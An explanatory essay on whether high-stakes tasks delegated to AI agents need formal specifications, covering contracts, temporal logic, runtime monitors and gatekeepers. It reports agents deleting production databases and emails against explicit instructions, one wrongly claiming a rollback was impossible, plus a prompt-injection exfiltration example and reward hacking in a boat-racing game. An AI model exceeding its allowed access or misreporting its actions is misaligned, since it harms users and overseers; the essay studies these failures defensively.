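# Formal or natural-language specifications for high-stakes AI delegation

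## What it means to specify a task formally

Delegating to an AI agent means giving it a task and the authority to carry it out. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as any AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. People now give agents refunds, payments, software changes and the control of infrastructure to handle, mostly by describing what they want in ordinary language. Some researchers think consequential work needs a formal specification before it starts. Such a specification states, in a language with exact syntax and meaning, what a result or an action must satisfy, so that a machine can check it. Other researchers think ordinary language is enough, perhaps with a few hard rules around it.

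Whoever delegates a task also passes on authority and responsibility, as Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) stress in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, so somebody has to answer for the outcome. Answering for it gets harder as the possible harm grows. A delegated task is high-stakes when a mistake could do large or irreversible harm, or harm third parties.

High-stakes tasks are more common in conversations with chatbots than in actions taken by agents. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, used a language model to grade 249,834 conversations with the chatbot Claude by how reversible an error would be, who would see it and how much damage it could do. About 12% were in the top tier, though in those chats a person still decided whether to act on the advice. Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls (single requests from an agent to a piece of software)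 and estimated that 0.8%, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, though it could not always tell real actions from simulated ones.

The taxonomy in *Revisable by Design* (2026) classes an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if compensation would cost too much, so the classification depends partly on the budget. A single instruction can permit both reversible and irreversible actions. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder." An agent could reasonably follow this request by moving a thumbnail to the Trash, where it stays recoverable for 30 days, but permanently deleting the thumbnail would also fit the wording. The wish to be able to get the file back is tacit intent, something a person takes for granted but has not stated and may be unable to state. The intent gap is the distance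 between what the person means and what the system does.

People seem to care more about whether a task's effects are reversible or visible to outsiders than about its stakes in the abstract. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students rated tasks they gave to a general-purpose agent. They rated the task that the researchers had framed as highest-stakes similarly to the low-stakes ones. They trusted the agent less and wanted more confirmation on a different task, whose effects were hard to reverse and visible to outsiders. The tasks differed in several ways, so the study cannot separate the effect of irreversibility from that of visibility.

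### Specifying and verifying

A specification states what must hold and leaves open how to bring it about. Van Lamsweerde's *Formal Specification* calls a specification formal if its language has rules for which sentences are well formed (a syntax), what they mean (a semantics) and what can be concluded from them (a proof theory). Van Lamsweerde adds that people often confuse "formal" with "precise". The plain-English instruction "Never delete a file permanently without asking me" is precise enough for most purposes but isn't formal.

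Precise wording helps a good deal even without formality. When Pochampally gave three models written policies that settled each case, they scored between 97.3% and 100% in balanced accuracy, a measure that gives each possible decision equal weight. Formality adds a verdict that does not depend on how a model reads the sentence.

Verification is the separate job of checking that a program or an action meets the specification. A verifier is a program that proves this for all covered cases, or checks a proof of it. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, thinks specifications are now scarcer than verification tools, since the tools have had decades to mature but can't be used without a specification.

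No verifier can tell whether the specification was the right one. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, the 1969 paper behind much of this field, says that proof can show a program does what its user intends, provided that someone can describe those intentions rigorously. Van Lamsweerde holds that specifications are never formal in the first place. People have to work out in natural language which properties they care about, and every symbol needs an informal account of what it refers to. For example, a rule about `refund(x)` is of little use until someone decides whether store credit counts as a refund.

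### One request, from prose to a formal language

Lahiri gives the example of asking a coding model to remove duplicates from a list of integers. For the list [1,2,3,2,4], the person could mean "keep one copy of each number", which gives [1,2,3,4], or "throw out every number that occurs more than once", which gives [1,3,4]. A typical model writes code for the first meaning, which would be wrong if the person meant the second.

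The easiest fix is to add a sentence, such as "if a number appears twice, drop both copies". A human programmer would now get it right, and a model probably would too. But no machine can execute that sentence as a check on the output, so a person or a model still has to judge whether the output satisfies it.

A test pairs an input with its expected output: `remove_duplicates([1,2,3,2,4]) == [1,3,4]`. This is already formal, and it rules out the wrong reading on that list. But it doesn't specify the output for any other list, so a program that always returns [1,3,4] would pass.

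An executable postcondition is a condition on the output that the computer evaluates each time the program runs. Lahiri's version requires that every number in the result occur exactly once in the input, and that every number occurring exactly once in the input be in the result. It applies to any list, and it rejects [1,2,3,4]. But it also accepts [4,3,1] and even [1,1,3,4], because neither requirement restricts order or repeats in the result, so the test was stricter on this one list.

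A logical contract states the condition for all possible inputs in a language such as Dafny, whose verifier tries to prove, before the program ever runs, that the code meets it. With *a* for the input and *r* for the result, it could read:

for every x: x ∈ r ⇔ count(x, a) = 1, and r is a subsequence of a

A subsequence is what remains of a list after deleting entries without moving the others. Requiring the result to be a subsequence of the input goes beyond Lahiri's postcondition. It rules out both [4,3,1], which changes the order, and [1,1,3,4], which contains a second 1 that is not in the input. Exactly one result now satisfies the contract for each list.

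The far end of the spectrum is a domain-specific language, a notation for one narrow kind of task in which the specification is complete enough for a tool to generate the program. In a language for filtering lists, where filters always preserve order, the whole request could be `keep x where count(x) = 1`. If the tool also produces a proof that the program meets the specification, the process is called verified synthesis. Lahiri describes a working case, 3DGen, in which AI agents translate the prose of internet standards into such a language. It has produced verified parsers (programs that read incoming data) for 20 network protocol formats.

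Somebody still has to choose the right line. The same imaginary language could offer `keep first copy of x`, which is equally exact and gives [1,2,3,4]. Researchers call it autoformalization when software translates natural language into a formal language. The software can choose the wrong line, just as a model can write the wrong program.

A specification is sound if it rejects no correct behaviour and complete if it rejects every incorrect behaviour. Lahiri's postcondition is sound for the person who wanted [1,3,4], but incomplete if that person cares about order. The postcondition "the result must be shorter than the input" is unsound. It holds for the input [1,2,3,2,4] but rejects the right answer for the input [1,3,4], where there is nothing to remove.

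Whether a specification is sound and complete depends on an intention that exists only in someone's head, so researchers have to estimate both properties. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023) tested model-written postconditions against a reference solution, which a sound postcondition should accept, and against faulty programs, which a complete one should reject. The faulty programs came from having GPT-3.5 attempt each problem and keeping the attempts that failed a test.

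### Conditions before, during and after a run

The contract for removing duplicates constrains only the result. Many tasks also need a condition on the starting point. The standard notation for both conditions is the Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}, which means that if the precondition P holds before the command C runs, and C finishes, then the postcondition Q holds afterwards. For a refund, P could be "the customer has paid for the order", C the call that issues the refund, and Q "the customer's balance has risen by the price". A contract consists of the precondition and the postcondition.

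Hoare illustrated the idea with a program that divides x by y by repeated subtraction. It starts with a remainder r = x and a quotient q = 0. While y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. For 17 divided by 5, the pair (r, q) takes the values (17, 0), (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3), and r + y × q equals 17 after every pass.

An invariant is a condition that must hold throughout a run. Here the invariant is the equation, and the proof relies on it. The equation holds at the start and each pass preserves it, so it still holds at the end, when r is smaller than y. Those two conditions together define "quotient and remainder". The specification must also say when to check the invariant, because the equation briefly fails partway through a pass, after r has shrunk and before q has grown. For an agent, the invariant could be "today's refunds never total more than $5,000", checked at each tool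 call.

Agents also need rules about order. Such a rule applies to a trace, the ordered record of an agent's tool calls with their inputs and results. Temporal logic supplies the vocabulary, adding operators for "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. "Approval comes before every refund" looks like an easy case. A standard catalogue, *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, renders "S precedes P" as ¬P W S, where W means that the left side must hold until the right side occurs, or forever if it never does. With the refund filled in, that becomes:

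¬refund W approval

Under this formula, the agent may not pay any refund until an approval arrives. After that, the formula restricts nothing, so one approval would permit fifty refunds. To cover every refund, the rule has to tie each one to its own approval: ¬refund(x) W approval(x), for every request number x. The rule languages in *MENTOR* (2026) and *AgentLTL* (2026) both allow such variables, whose values come from the tool calls. Even then, the agent could pay request 1041 twice, so the author needs another rule to prevent repeat payments.

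Approval before refund is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. If an agent breaks it, the violation occurs at an identifiable moment, and nothing later in the run can repair it. A liveness property requires that something eventually happens. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, give the example of a company that must eventually pay any valid invoice it receives. The company complies whether it pays at once or months later, so no one can say on any particular day that it has broken the rule.

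Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, proved that every property of a program's runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Hoare's division program shows why both matter. If y is 0, the program loops forever, subtracting 0 from r. The triple still holds because it states only a safety property, that the answer is correct if the program finishes. Termination is a liveness property and needs a separate proof.

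A runtime monitor is a program that checks each action an agent proposes against the specification and blocks violations. It can block an unapproved refund, but it can't block a missed payment, because there is no action to block. Monitors that can only halt a run at the first violation, the kind Schneider analysed in *Enforceable Security Policies*, can enforce only safety properties. Adding a deadline turns a requirement to pay into a safety property, because "pay within 30 days" has definitely been violated if no payment has been made by day 31. A monitor can also wait until the session ends. The one in Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo's *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) keeps an unmet obligation open and records a failure only if the session closes before the obligation is met.

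### How many cases a check covers

There are about 10⁴⁸ different lists of five 32-bit integers, and each test covers only one. Hoare described programmers who try a reasonable variety of cases and then believe that the program will always work, and most programmers still work this way.

A runtime check covers every list the program receives, but it catches an error only when the error occurs, which may be too late if the check runs after the action. A proof covers all 10⁴⁸ lists, and lists of every other length, before the program first runs.

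A proof applies only where its assumptions are true. Hoare's proofs hold only if the machine's arithmetic obeys their axioms, and computers differ in how they handle numbers too large to store. A proof about the consequences of an agent's actions on bank accounts or power grids also needs a world model, a mathematical description of how actions affect the environment. Relying on such a model is a far bigger assumption than relying on axioms about integers.

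### What a requirement of formality leaves undecided

Two people can both favour "requiring formal specifications" and have quite different policies in mind. For example, one may want the user to write the specification, while the other may want the agent to draft it for the user to approve. Requiring users to write it would go against how they usually make requests. In 41% of the conversations that Shao and colleagues studied, the user asked for everything at once, which is the bottom of the scale for breaking a task into steps. Requests in the top tier of stakes were only about a fifth more specific than trivial ones.

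The duty could also fall on the operator, the company that deploys the agent, which would write its refund policy once for all customers. Writing rules once a year, as a bank might, is a much lighter burden than requiring every customer to write them for each request. Alamdari and colleagues mainly consider this case, in which product developers and outside evaluators state rules, some from regulators, and check a system against them. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) says institutions already delegate this way, by ratifying rules rather than individual actions.

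A specification can state the goal (what the task should achieve) or only the limits (what the agent must not do along the way). The list contract states a goal in full. A formal goal for the Downloads folder would need a definition of clutter, which few people could supply, whereas the limit "no permanent deletion" takes one line. *Toward a Science of Intent* uses limits of this sort. Its "delegation envelope" is a set of authorised actions. The agent acts freely inside it, asks at the boundary, and escalates or abstains outside. A travel example in *MENTOR* combines both kinds, since the agent must check the distance before it books anything (a limit) and the booking must eventually succeed (a goal).

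A specification that contains only limits is easy to satisfy. An agent that does nothing all day never issues an unapproved refund, so it has perfect conformance, meaning that its trace agrees with the written specification, but it has failed at the task. Limits correspond only loosely to safety properties, and goals only loosely to liveness properties. Hoare's postcondition for division, for example, describes a goal, but the requirement that the answer be right if the program finishes is a safety property.

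The remaining choice is when to check. A gatekeeper, a component that lets an AI system's output take effect only after a check or proof succeeds, can examine a whole plan or program in advance. A runtime monitor checks each call during the run, and an auditor reads the log afterwards. The same rule can serve at more than one of these points. Xiao and colleagues use a single compiled rule both to block calls during a run and to grade finished traces. Checking afterwards is enough for a draft email, because the user can discard it. After an irreversible payment, an audit can establish what went wrong and help prevent a repeat, but it can't recover the money.

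## The case for requiring formal specifications

### Ambiguity

The oldest argument for formality dates from the late 1970s, when people already hoped to program computers in their native languages. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought they would regret it. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, he accepted that a machine programmed this way would do more of the work, but he doubted that the person would do less. The person and the machine also have to communicate, and a looser way of communicating can add work for both.

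His main premise was that formal notation rules out nonsense. Anyone who manipulates a formal text has to follow a few simple rules, and breaking one is easy to detect. Ordinary language lacks this check, so people readily write statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". For example, a manager might tell an agent to "refund everyone affected by last week's outage" without specifying whether that includes customers who never tried to log in. In a formal language, the manager would have to define `affected(customer)` or get an error message. An agent given the English sentence can pick its own definition and start issuing refunds.

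Dijkstra also argued from the history of mathematics. He thought Greek mathematics stalled because it stayed verbal and pictorial, and that later progress depended on the symbols of Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole. Even if he was right about the history, it shows only that notation helps people reason about hard problems, and delegating a task is not always a hard problem.

Dijkstra also suspected that machines programmable in a native language would be as difficult to make as to use. More than a billion people now use such machines, but his point that natural language can hide nonsense holds up better. A model that guesses sensibly will misread instructions less often, but unless it stops to ask, the manager gets no warning that it had to guess. Formal specifications don't entirely remove the problem either. Computers, as Dijkstra said, can carry out nonsensical instructions, and if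 a manager defines `affected` wrongly, the refunds will follow that wrong definition.

### Scale

Someone who reads the result can still catch a wrong guess, but Lahiri starts from the premise that people are reading less and less of it. Around 2021, coding models suggested a line or a small block at a time, and developers looked at each suggestion before accepting it. Agents now write entire features, and many developers accept the code with little or no review, a habit known as vibe coding. Lahiri's other premise is that generated code looks right, compiles and often passes a few tests even when it is wrong, so its mistakes are harder to spot than those in handwritten code.

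Lahiri concludes that formal specifications are now the "only" scalable way to check that code matches what the user wanted. On this view, the requirement has also become easier to meet, because the models that write the code can draft the specifications.

The argument works only if a specification takes much less effort to review than the code does. Some specifications clearly do. Lahiri says that a single well-chosen class invariant, a key property that holds a whole module together, can replace hundreds of specifications of individual functions. A daily cap on an agent's refunds takes seconds to read and covers any number of payments. A full statement of what a payroll system should do would be far longer, and reviewers might skim that too. Lahiri acknowledges that results so far come mainly from self-contained functions in benchmarks, and leaves open what a postcondition would mean for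 a machine learning pipeline.

"Only" also seems too strong, because a second model can review code at any volume. Its approval is weaker evidence than a proof, since it might misread the request in the same way as the first model.

Agents' actions raise the same problem as their code. In *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), Erik Meijer, a programming-language designer who has worked at Microsoft and Meta, argues that users who have to approve every tool call grow tired of the warnings and click "Allow" without reading. If a security team reviews the logs instead, it may catch problems too late. An automatic check applies to every call in the same way, however many there are.

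### Instructions that agents ignored

A written instruction is part of the model's input, alongside the task, files and tool outputs. The model usually follows it, but nothing forces it to. A runtime monitor sits outside the model, so it can block an action regardless of the model's reasoning. Supporters of formal rules conclude that any important limit should be a rule that a monitor checks. Several agents have broken limits that were only written instructions, sometimes causing serious damage.

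In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an AI agent from the company Replit. He had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning the agent should change nothing. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. He recovered the data himself. By SaaStr's account, the database held 1,206 records of executives, and the agent's instructions had included eleven warnings in capital letters.

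A twelfth warning would probably not have saved the database, but saving it didn't require a formal specification either. SaaStr thinks the biggest issue was the agent's direct access to production data, the live data the business runs on. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by separating development databases from production ones "to prevent this categorically" (quoted in Tom's Hardware). According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and can read it only through a read-only copy. The agent can still affect the production database indirectly, because changes to the structure of the development database, including deleted tables, carry over when the user publishes an app. Replit flags any changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

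The freeze is a harder case because it is a rule about time. SaaStr complained that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze and doubted that a new planning-only mode would fix this. In the notation used for "no refund before approval", a freeze is ¬change W lifted. But a switch that made the whole project read-only until Lemkin turned it off would have enforced the same rule, without Lemkin having to learn any logic.

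Access was also the main problem in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. A coding agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's test environment. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them, according to Chandler's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (2026). The agent tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting what turned out to be the production database. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

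Railway, which hosted the database, published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine that worked for everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project or environment, and one limited to staging could not have deleted the live database. Customers who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel, but deletions through its programming interface took effect immediately. Railway has since recovered the customer's data and added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

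A more elaborate rule might not have stopped the PocketOS agent, because it sent its request straight to Railway's servers with a general-purpose command. A monitor that watched only for a tool named `delete_database` would have missed it. Where a check is placed can matter more than the language the rule is written in. The incident still gives some support for requiring a written specification. Abdelwahab writes that the easiest way to set up Railway produced a token with more access than the work needed. Someone required to write down what the agent could access might have noticed the excess.

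Permissions are a poorer fit for the case of Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. In February 2026 she asked an agent built with the software OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to", as quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier parts of a session to save space, and the instruction was lost. The agent began deleting emails, and Yue had to run to her computer to stop it, as Goldman (2026) recounts in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*. She had repeatedly told it to stop, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*.

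Read-only access would have protected the emails while the agent was making suggestions. But Yue presumably wanted it to delete some of them after she approved, and turning on full access at that point would have let it delete all the others too. A rule that ties each deletion to its own approval is better:

¬delete(x) W approve(x), for every email x

Compaction can't remove this rule if it is stored outside the model's context. Of these incidents, Yue's best supports the case for rules that can express more than a permission, although a confirmation button in the mail program would enforce the same rule.

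Agents can also do damage without disobeying anyone. In a July 2026 statement quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explained why GPT-5.6 had deleted some users' files. Most of those users had given the model full access without a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. The model tried to redefine `$HOME`, the variable that points to the user's main folder, and then deleted the real folder by mistake. A sandbox that excluded that folder would have protected it.

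These incidents don't tell us how often agents break written rules, because the news rarely covers agents that obey. But they do show that agents can break even emphatically worded rules, and that ordinary access controls would have prevented most of the harm. Supporters of requiring formal specifications can answer that a permission is itself a formal specification, because it has an exact meaning and a machine enforces it. That seems right, but companies have been setting permissions for decades, so the requirement becomes far more modest.

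### Unsafe until proved safe

Permissions aren't enough when each action is acceptable by itself but the combination isn't. In an example from *Guardians of the Agents*, a user asks an agent to fetch and summarise her emails, one of which contains instructions to send the summary to an outside address without mentioning it. This attack, called a prompt injection, works because models don't reliably distinguish instructions from data. The agent has to read mail for this task and send it for others, so removing either permission would make it much less useful. The paper's rule instead forbids any flow of information from the fetched emails into a message to someone outside the company. A program can check the agent's plan for such a flow before any of it runs.

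Meijer (2026), in *Return of the Theorem*, extends this into a general presumption that every plan is unsafe until there is a proof that it is safe. Courts presume people innocent because convicting an innocent person is worse for society than freeing a guilty one. Meijer argues that the reverse holds for agents. Allowing an unsafe action can do great harm, whereas refusing a safe one does little, because the agent can just write another plan.

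Meijer illustrates this with a car dealer's chatbot that a customer talked into selling a car for $1. Under the proposal, the agent could not agree to anything directly. It would have to write its plan as a short program, in a language that looks like English but has an exact logical meaning. The dealer would also have to formalise its business rules, such as the price of each model and a ban on selling below a floor price. The plan then defines a set of deals that it could lead to, each consisting of a customer, a model and a price, and the rules define the set of deals that the dealer permits. The plan is safe if every deal in it is a permitted one:

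deals(plan) ⊆ deals(rules)

To check this, Meijer uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for a counterexample, which here would be a deal that the plan allows but the rules forbid. If the floor price is $20,000, the $1 sale is a counterexample, so the plan never runs. The model can also supply a proof of safety for an independent program to check. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, just as checking a completed Sudoku is easier than solving it. A bogus proof fails the check, so nobody has to trust the model. In *I've never seen anything scarier than an LLM with tool calls*, Meijer (2026) also has agents submit plans with machine-checkable safety proofs before anything runs.

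Meijer calls the arrangement "watertight". That is plausible for the dealer's rules, which the dealer writes and the model can't change, but less so for the customer's request, which autoformalization may mistranslate before any proof begins.

The presumption also depends on refusals doing little harm. In a car sale, the customer can wait a few seconds for another plan. But suppose an agent has to pay a supplier by midnight, or close a valve, and no plan passes because the rules don't cover the situation. Doing nothing is then harmful, so someone needs to have decided in advance what happens. The requirement may also make agents less useful. Meijer wrote in 2025 that nobody had formally measured how agents perform when they must plan their tool calls in advance, though he saw strong indications that doing so improves their reasoning.

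### Adversarial pressure

The email example involves a human attacker, but Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who works on provably safe AI, expects attacks from AI systems themselves. He argues that a complex system without a proof of its safety properties very likely has flaws, and that sufficiently capable AI systems will find and exploit those flaws. He concludes that only safety approaches that use formal proof can hold up against powerful AI, and he favours placing a gatekeeper between such AI and the world.

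Testing can't provide the same assurance because, as Meijer points out, evaluations of AI models can reveal harmful behaviour but can't establish its absence. Tests of ordinary software have the same limitation, and people usually accept it because many flaws never cause trouble. Accepting it is much riskier when something is searching for the flaws.

But the argument also raises the standard for the specification, because if a capable system will find every weakness, it will presumably also find whatever the specification omits. Omohundro accepts a version of this for hardware. Proofs about software are enough if the adversary can attack only through the intended digital channels, but protection against physical attacks requires a model of the device and of what the attacker can do.

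The argument seems strongest for a small component with few entry points, such as the program that releases payments. It is much harder to say what the proof should cover for an agent with broad powers. The deletions at Replit and PocketOS also do little to support the argument, since the agents there were apparently trying to finish ordinary tasks and had far too much access.

### Accountability

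After an agent has done harm, people want to know whether it stayed within its authority. A natural-language specification can be read in more than one way, and by then each party has a reason to prefer a particular reading. The agent's own account may not help. Replit's agent said it had panicked, and it wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. With a formal specification written beforehand and a log of the tool calls, everyone gets the same answer.

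That answer can still be a bad one, as another example from *Guardians of the Agents* shows. A user asks a model to delete two files, foo.txt and bar.txt. The model writes a plan that deletes `*.txt`, meaning every text file in the folder, because the plan is shorter that way. Suppose the formal request was only that the two files be gone afterwards:

foo.txt ∉ fileSystem ∧ bar.txt ∉ fileSystem

The plan satisfies it, and Meijer remarks that the model therefore "bears no blame". The remedy is a frame condition, which states what must stay the same. Meijer adds one to the deletion tool so that it leaves alone any file that doesn't match the pattern it receives. This isn't enough by itself, because every text file matches `*.txt`. The request also needs a frame condition, which says that every file other than foo.txt and bar.txt must still be there.

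Hardly anyone would read the original English request as authorising the deletion of every text file. The formal version clearly but wrongly allowed it, and this moved the blame from the model to whoever wrote the postcondition. A company that writes its own refund rules can reasonably accept that responsibility, but a customer who clicked "approve" on a formula might not have understood what it left out. Formal specifications make accountability fairer only if the person held responsible was able to understand them.

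### Limits or goals

Enforceability is a reason to write an agent's limits formally, but not much of a reason to write the rest of its specification that way. A check can stop an agent from deleting a database, but it can't make the agent do its task well. In all of the incidents, the agent did something it shouldn't have, which is the kind of failure that limits are meant to prevent.

The arguments from ambiguity and scale would also support formal goals. The manager's request for refunds is a goal, and so is most of what developers ask coding agents to build. An agent can misread a goal without breaking any limit, for instance by refunding the wrong customers while staying under the daily cap. But these arguments require that someone can state the goal formally, with less effort than it takes to check the result. That may be easy for a refund, but it probably isn't possible for "make our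 website more welcoming".

Accountability mostly concerns an agent's limits, because the usual question after an accident is whether the agent exceeded its authority. It also concerns goals when people dispute whether the agent delivered what it was supposed to, as with a contractor.

Adversarial pressure is a reason to make at least the limits on an AI system formal. Omohundro would like to go further and have powerful AI systems accept only formal problem statements and return solutions with proofs, which makes every goal formal too. Meijer's position is close to this, since a plan has to do what the user asked as well as be safe. The dealer's price rules can show that a sale is safe, but showing that it is the right car requires a specification of the customer's request.

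## The case for natural language and judgment

Supporters of natural language think almost every request is hard to formalise, like "make our website more welcoming", even if it looks simple. They can accept that a machine enforces a formal rule more reliably than a written instruction, but they expect the rule to leave out most of what the person wanted. They think an agent that understands people will do better if it gets the request in ordinary words and uses its judgment about what the words leave out.

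### What a simple request leaves out

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was that most people can recognize a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how. If people's wishes are like this too, an instruction will usually have more unstated conditions than stated ones.

"Book me the cheapest flight to the meeting" sounds easy to formalise. Taken literally, it means:

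choose f to minimise price(f), where destination(f) = city(meeting) and arrival(f) < start(meeting)

The traveller probably also cares about several things that this leaves out:

- The flight should leave from wherever the traveller will be that day.
- It should land early enough for the trip from the airport, but not a week early.
- The price should include bags, and the taxi if the airport is far from the city.
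- Saving $30 isn't worth a 19-hour layover.
- The traveller may need a visa for the country where the plane stops.
- The name on the ticket has to match the passport.
- The trip shouldn't clash with anything important in the calendar.
- If the meeting might move, a refundable ticket is better.
- A colleague may have bought the ticket already.
- The traveller would presumably like to come home.

The English sentence omits all of this too, but a human assistant would fill in most of it without noticing. A program that only minimises the price would fill in none of it and would tend to find bad flights, because a 19-hour layover often makes a flight cheaper.

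Most of the list doesn't need a claim as strong as Polanyi's. Travellers could state nearly all of these conditions if someone asked, and a travel company could formalise them once for all its customers. The layover comes closest to knowledge that people can't put into words. Few travellers could write down how much they would pay to avoid an hour's wait at every time of day and on every kind of trip. They can still recognise a bad itinerary, so the agent could show them the flight before paying for it. This check works well for one flight, but much less so for a payroll run with 4,000 entries.

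### Why legal contracts have gaps

People have always delegated work to each other without specifying everything. Economists call the alternative a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why such contracts are routinely impossible to write. The parties can't foresee every situation, and working through even the foreseeable ones takes time and money. Courts can't verify some conditions, such as how hard a contractor tried. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later and would rather renegotiate then.

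A contract that looks complete usually isn't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe an order for 100 pounds of peas, to arrive next Tuesday, for $200. The order doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop, or whether the buyer has to pay for rotten peas. Law and custom supply the missing conditions, which lawyers call implied terms. If the parties still disagree, a court can decide what the contract should mean in a case neither of them anticipated.

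They apply this to a robot that earns a reward for every box it carries across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward depends only on the boxes. A human mover paid per box would walk around the vase. The mover knows that breaking it could mean paying for it or losing the job, and would probably feel bad about breaking it.

A reward function scores each outcome in terms exact enough for a machine to calculate, so it has much the same weakness as a formal goal. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets that earned points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such errors are routine and largely unavoidable, even for careful designers.

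Adding "don't break things" to the reward wouldn't solve the problem, because the boxes might hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think writing a community's norms into an AI system is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They want systems that can predict what people would condemn in a given situation, as the mover does.

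Their paper also draws a less obvious reason for caution from economic research. When one part of a job is easy to measure and another isn't, rewarding the measurable part can make the other part worse. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get more test practice and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. Similarly, a formal specification of a customer-service task might cover response times and refund limits but omit whether the customer felt fairly treated. An agent that tries hard to satisfy it could neglect the customer. This concern applies mainly to formal goals, because a limit such as a daily cap on refunds gives the agent nothing to maximise.

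Human contracts are an imperfect guide to AI delegation, because a human contractor has reasons to fill a contract's gaps well and an AI agent may not. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that fines and lost reputation would be hard to carry over to machines. They suggest that designers could build in something like guilt by penalizing a system for any action it predicts people would judge wrong. Even though complete contracts are impossible, companies still write down the terms they care about most and leave the rest to custom and the courts.

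### When the code is the whole agreement

The DAO was an investment fund that tried to operate without relying on custom or courts. It launched in April 2016 as a program on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Roughly 11.5 million ether, Ethereum's currency, came from about 18,000 people, who would vote on which projects to fund. The fund had no employees. Its published terms made the code the whole agreement, so no description in English could add to it or change it.

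In June 2016 an attacker took about 3.6 million ether from the DAO without breaking any rule in its code. The DAO let participants leave with their share of the money, but it paid out the share before resetting their balance to zero. The recipient could be another program, which ran as soon as the ether arrived. The attacker's program then requested the share again before the balance had changed, so the DAO paid again, and the cycle repeated many times.

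An open letter, supposedly from the attacker, claimed that the ether was legitimately theirs because the code allowed the withdrawals. The published terms gave this argument some support. Most participants considered the withdrawals theft anyway, and in July most of the Ethereum community adopted a change to the ledger that let investors recover their money. A minority objected to altering a ledger that was meant to be permanent and kept using the original, which still exists as Ethereum Classic. In effect, the majority added an implied term that participants may take only their own share. A court might have done the same, but here it required changing the currency's records and split the community.

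The DAO is a good example of a formal text that defeated its own purpose, but it is weaker evidence against formal specifications, because it had a program and no separate statement of what the program had to satisfy. If someone had tried to prove the invariant "no participant ever withdraws more than their share", and had allowed for calls from other programs, the proof would have failed and exposed the bug before any money was at risk. The case is strong evidence against making a formal text the final authority on what people agreed to, with nobody able to overrule it.

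### Models that share the background

Dijkstra's machines shared no background with their users, so programmers had to supply all of it. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, including complaints about layovers, so a current model given the flight request will probably fill in much of the list without being asked. In 2018 Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treated the ability to read a community's norms as something researchers still had to build, and models have since learned a good deal of it from text.

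AI companies have started to rely on their models' judgment. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes in ordinary English how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that some of the spec's rules compensated for models that couldn't reliably work out the right behaviour from general principles. For example, the spec once advised models to show their work on difficult calculations, which current models learn to do anyway.

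In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand what people intend and value, so that they can use good judgment where their instructions don't cover the situation. OpenAI thinks a model that only follows instructions literally will fail in the cases its users didn't anticipate, which is where they most need help (new passage on literalism, quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). But OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. If the model expects the user to regret a request, it should raise the concern and leave the decision to the user.

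*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026) describes one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that pays a user's bills automatically. If a payee's bank details have changed, the agent should ask before paying. The user doesn't have to foresee this, because the agent should know that new bank details can be a sign of fraud. The example also shows that a good judgment can quickly become a rule. "Ask before paying an account that this user has never paid" takes a single line in a formal language, and it would catch the same payment even if the agent noticed nothing odd.

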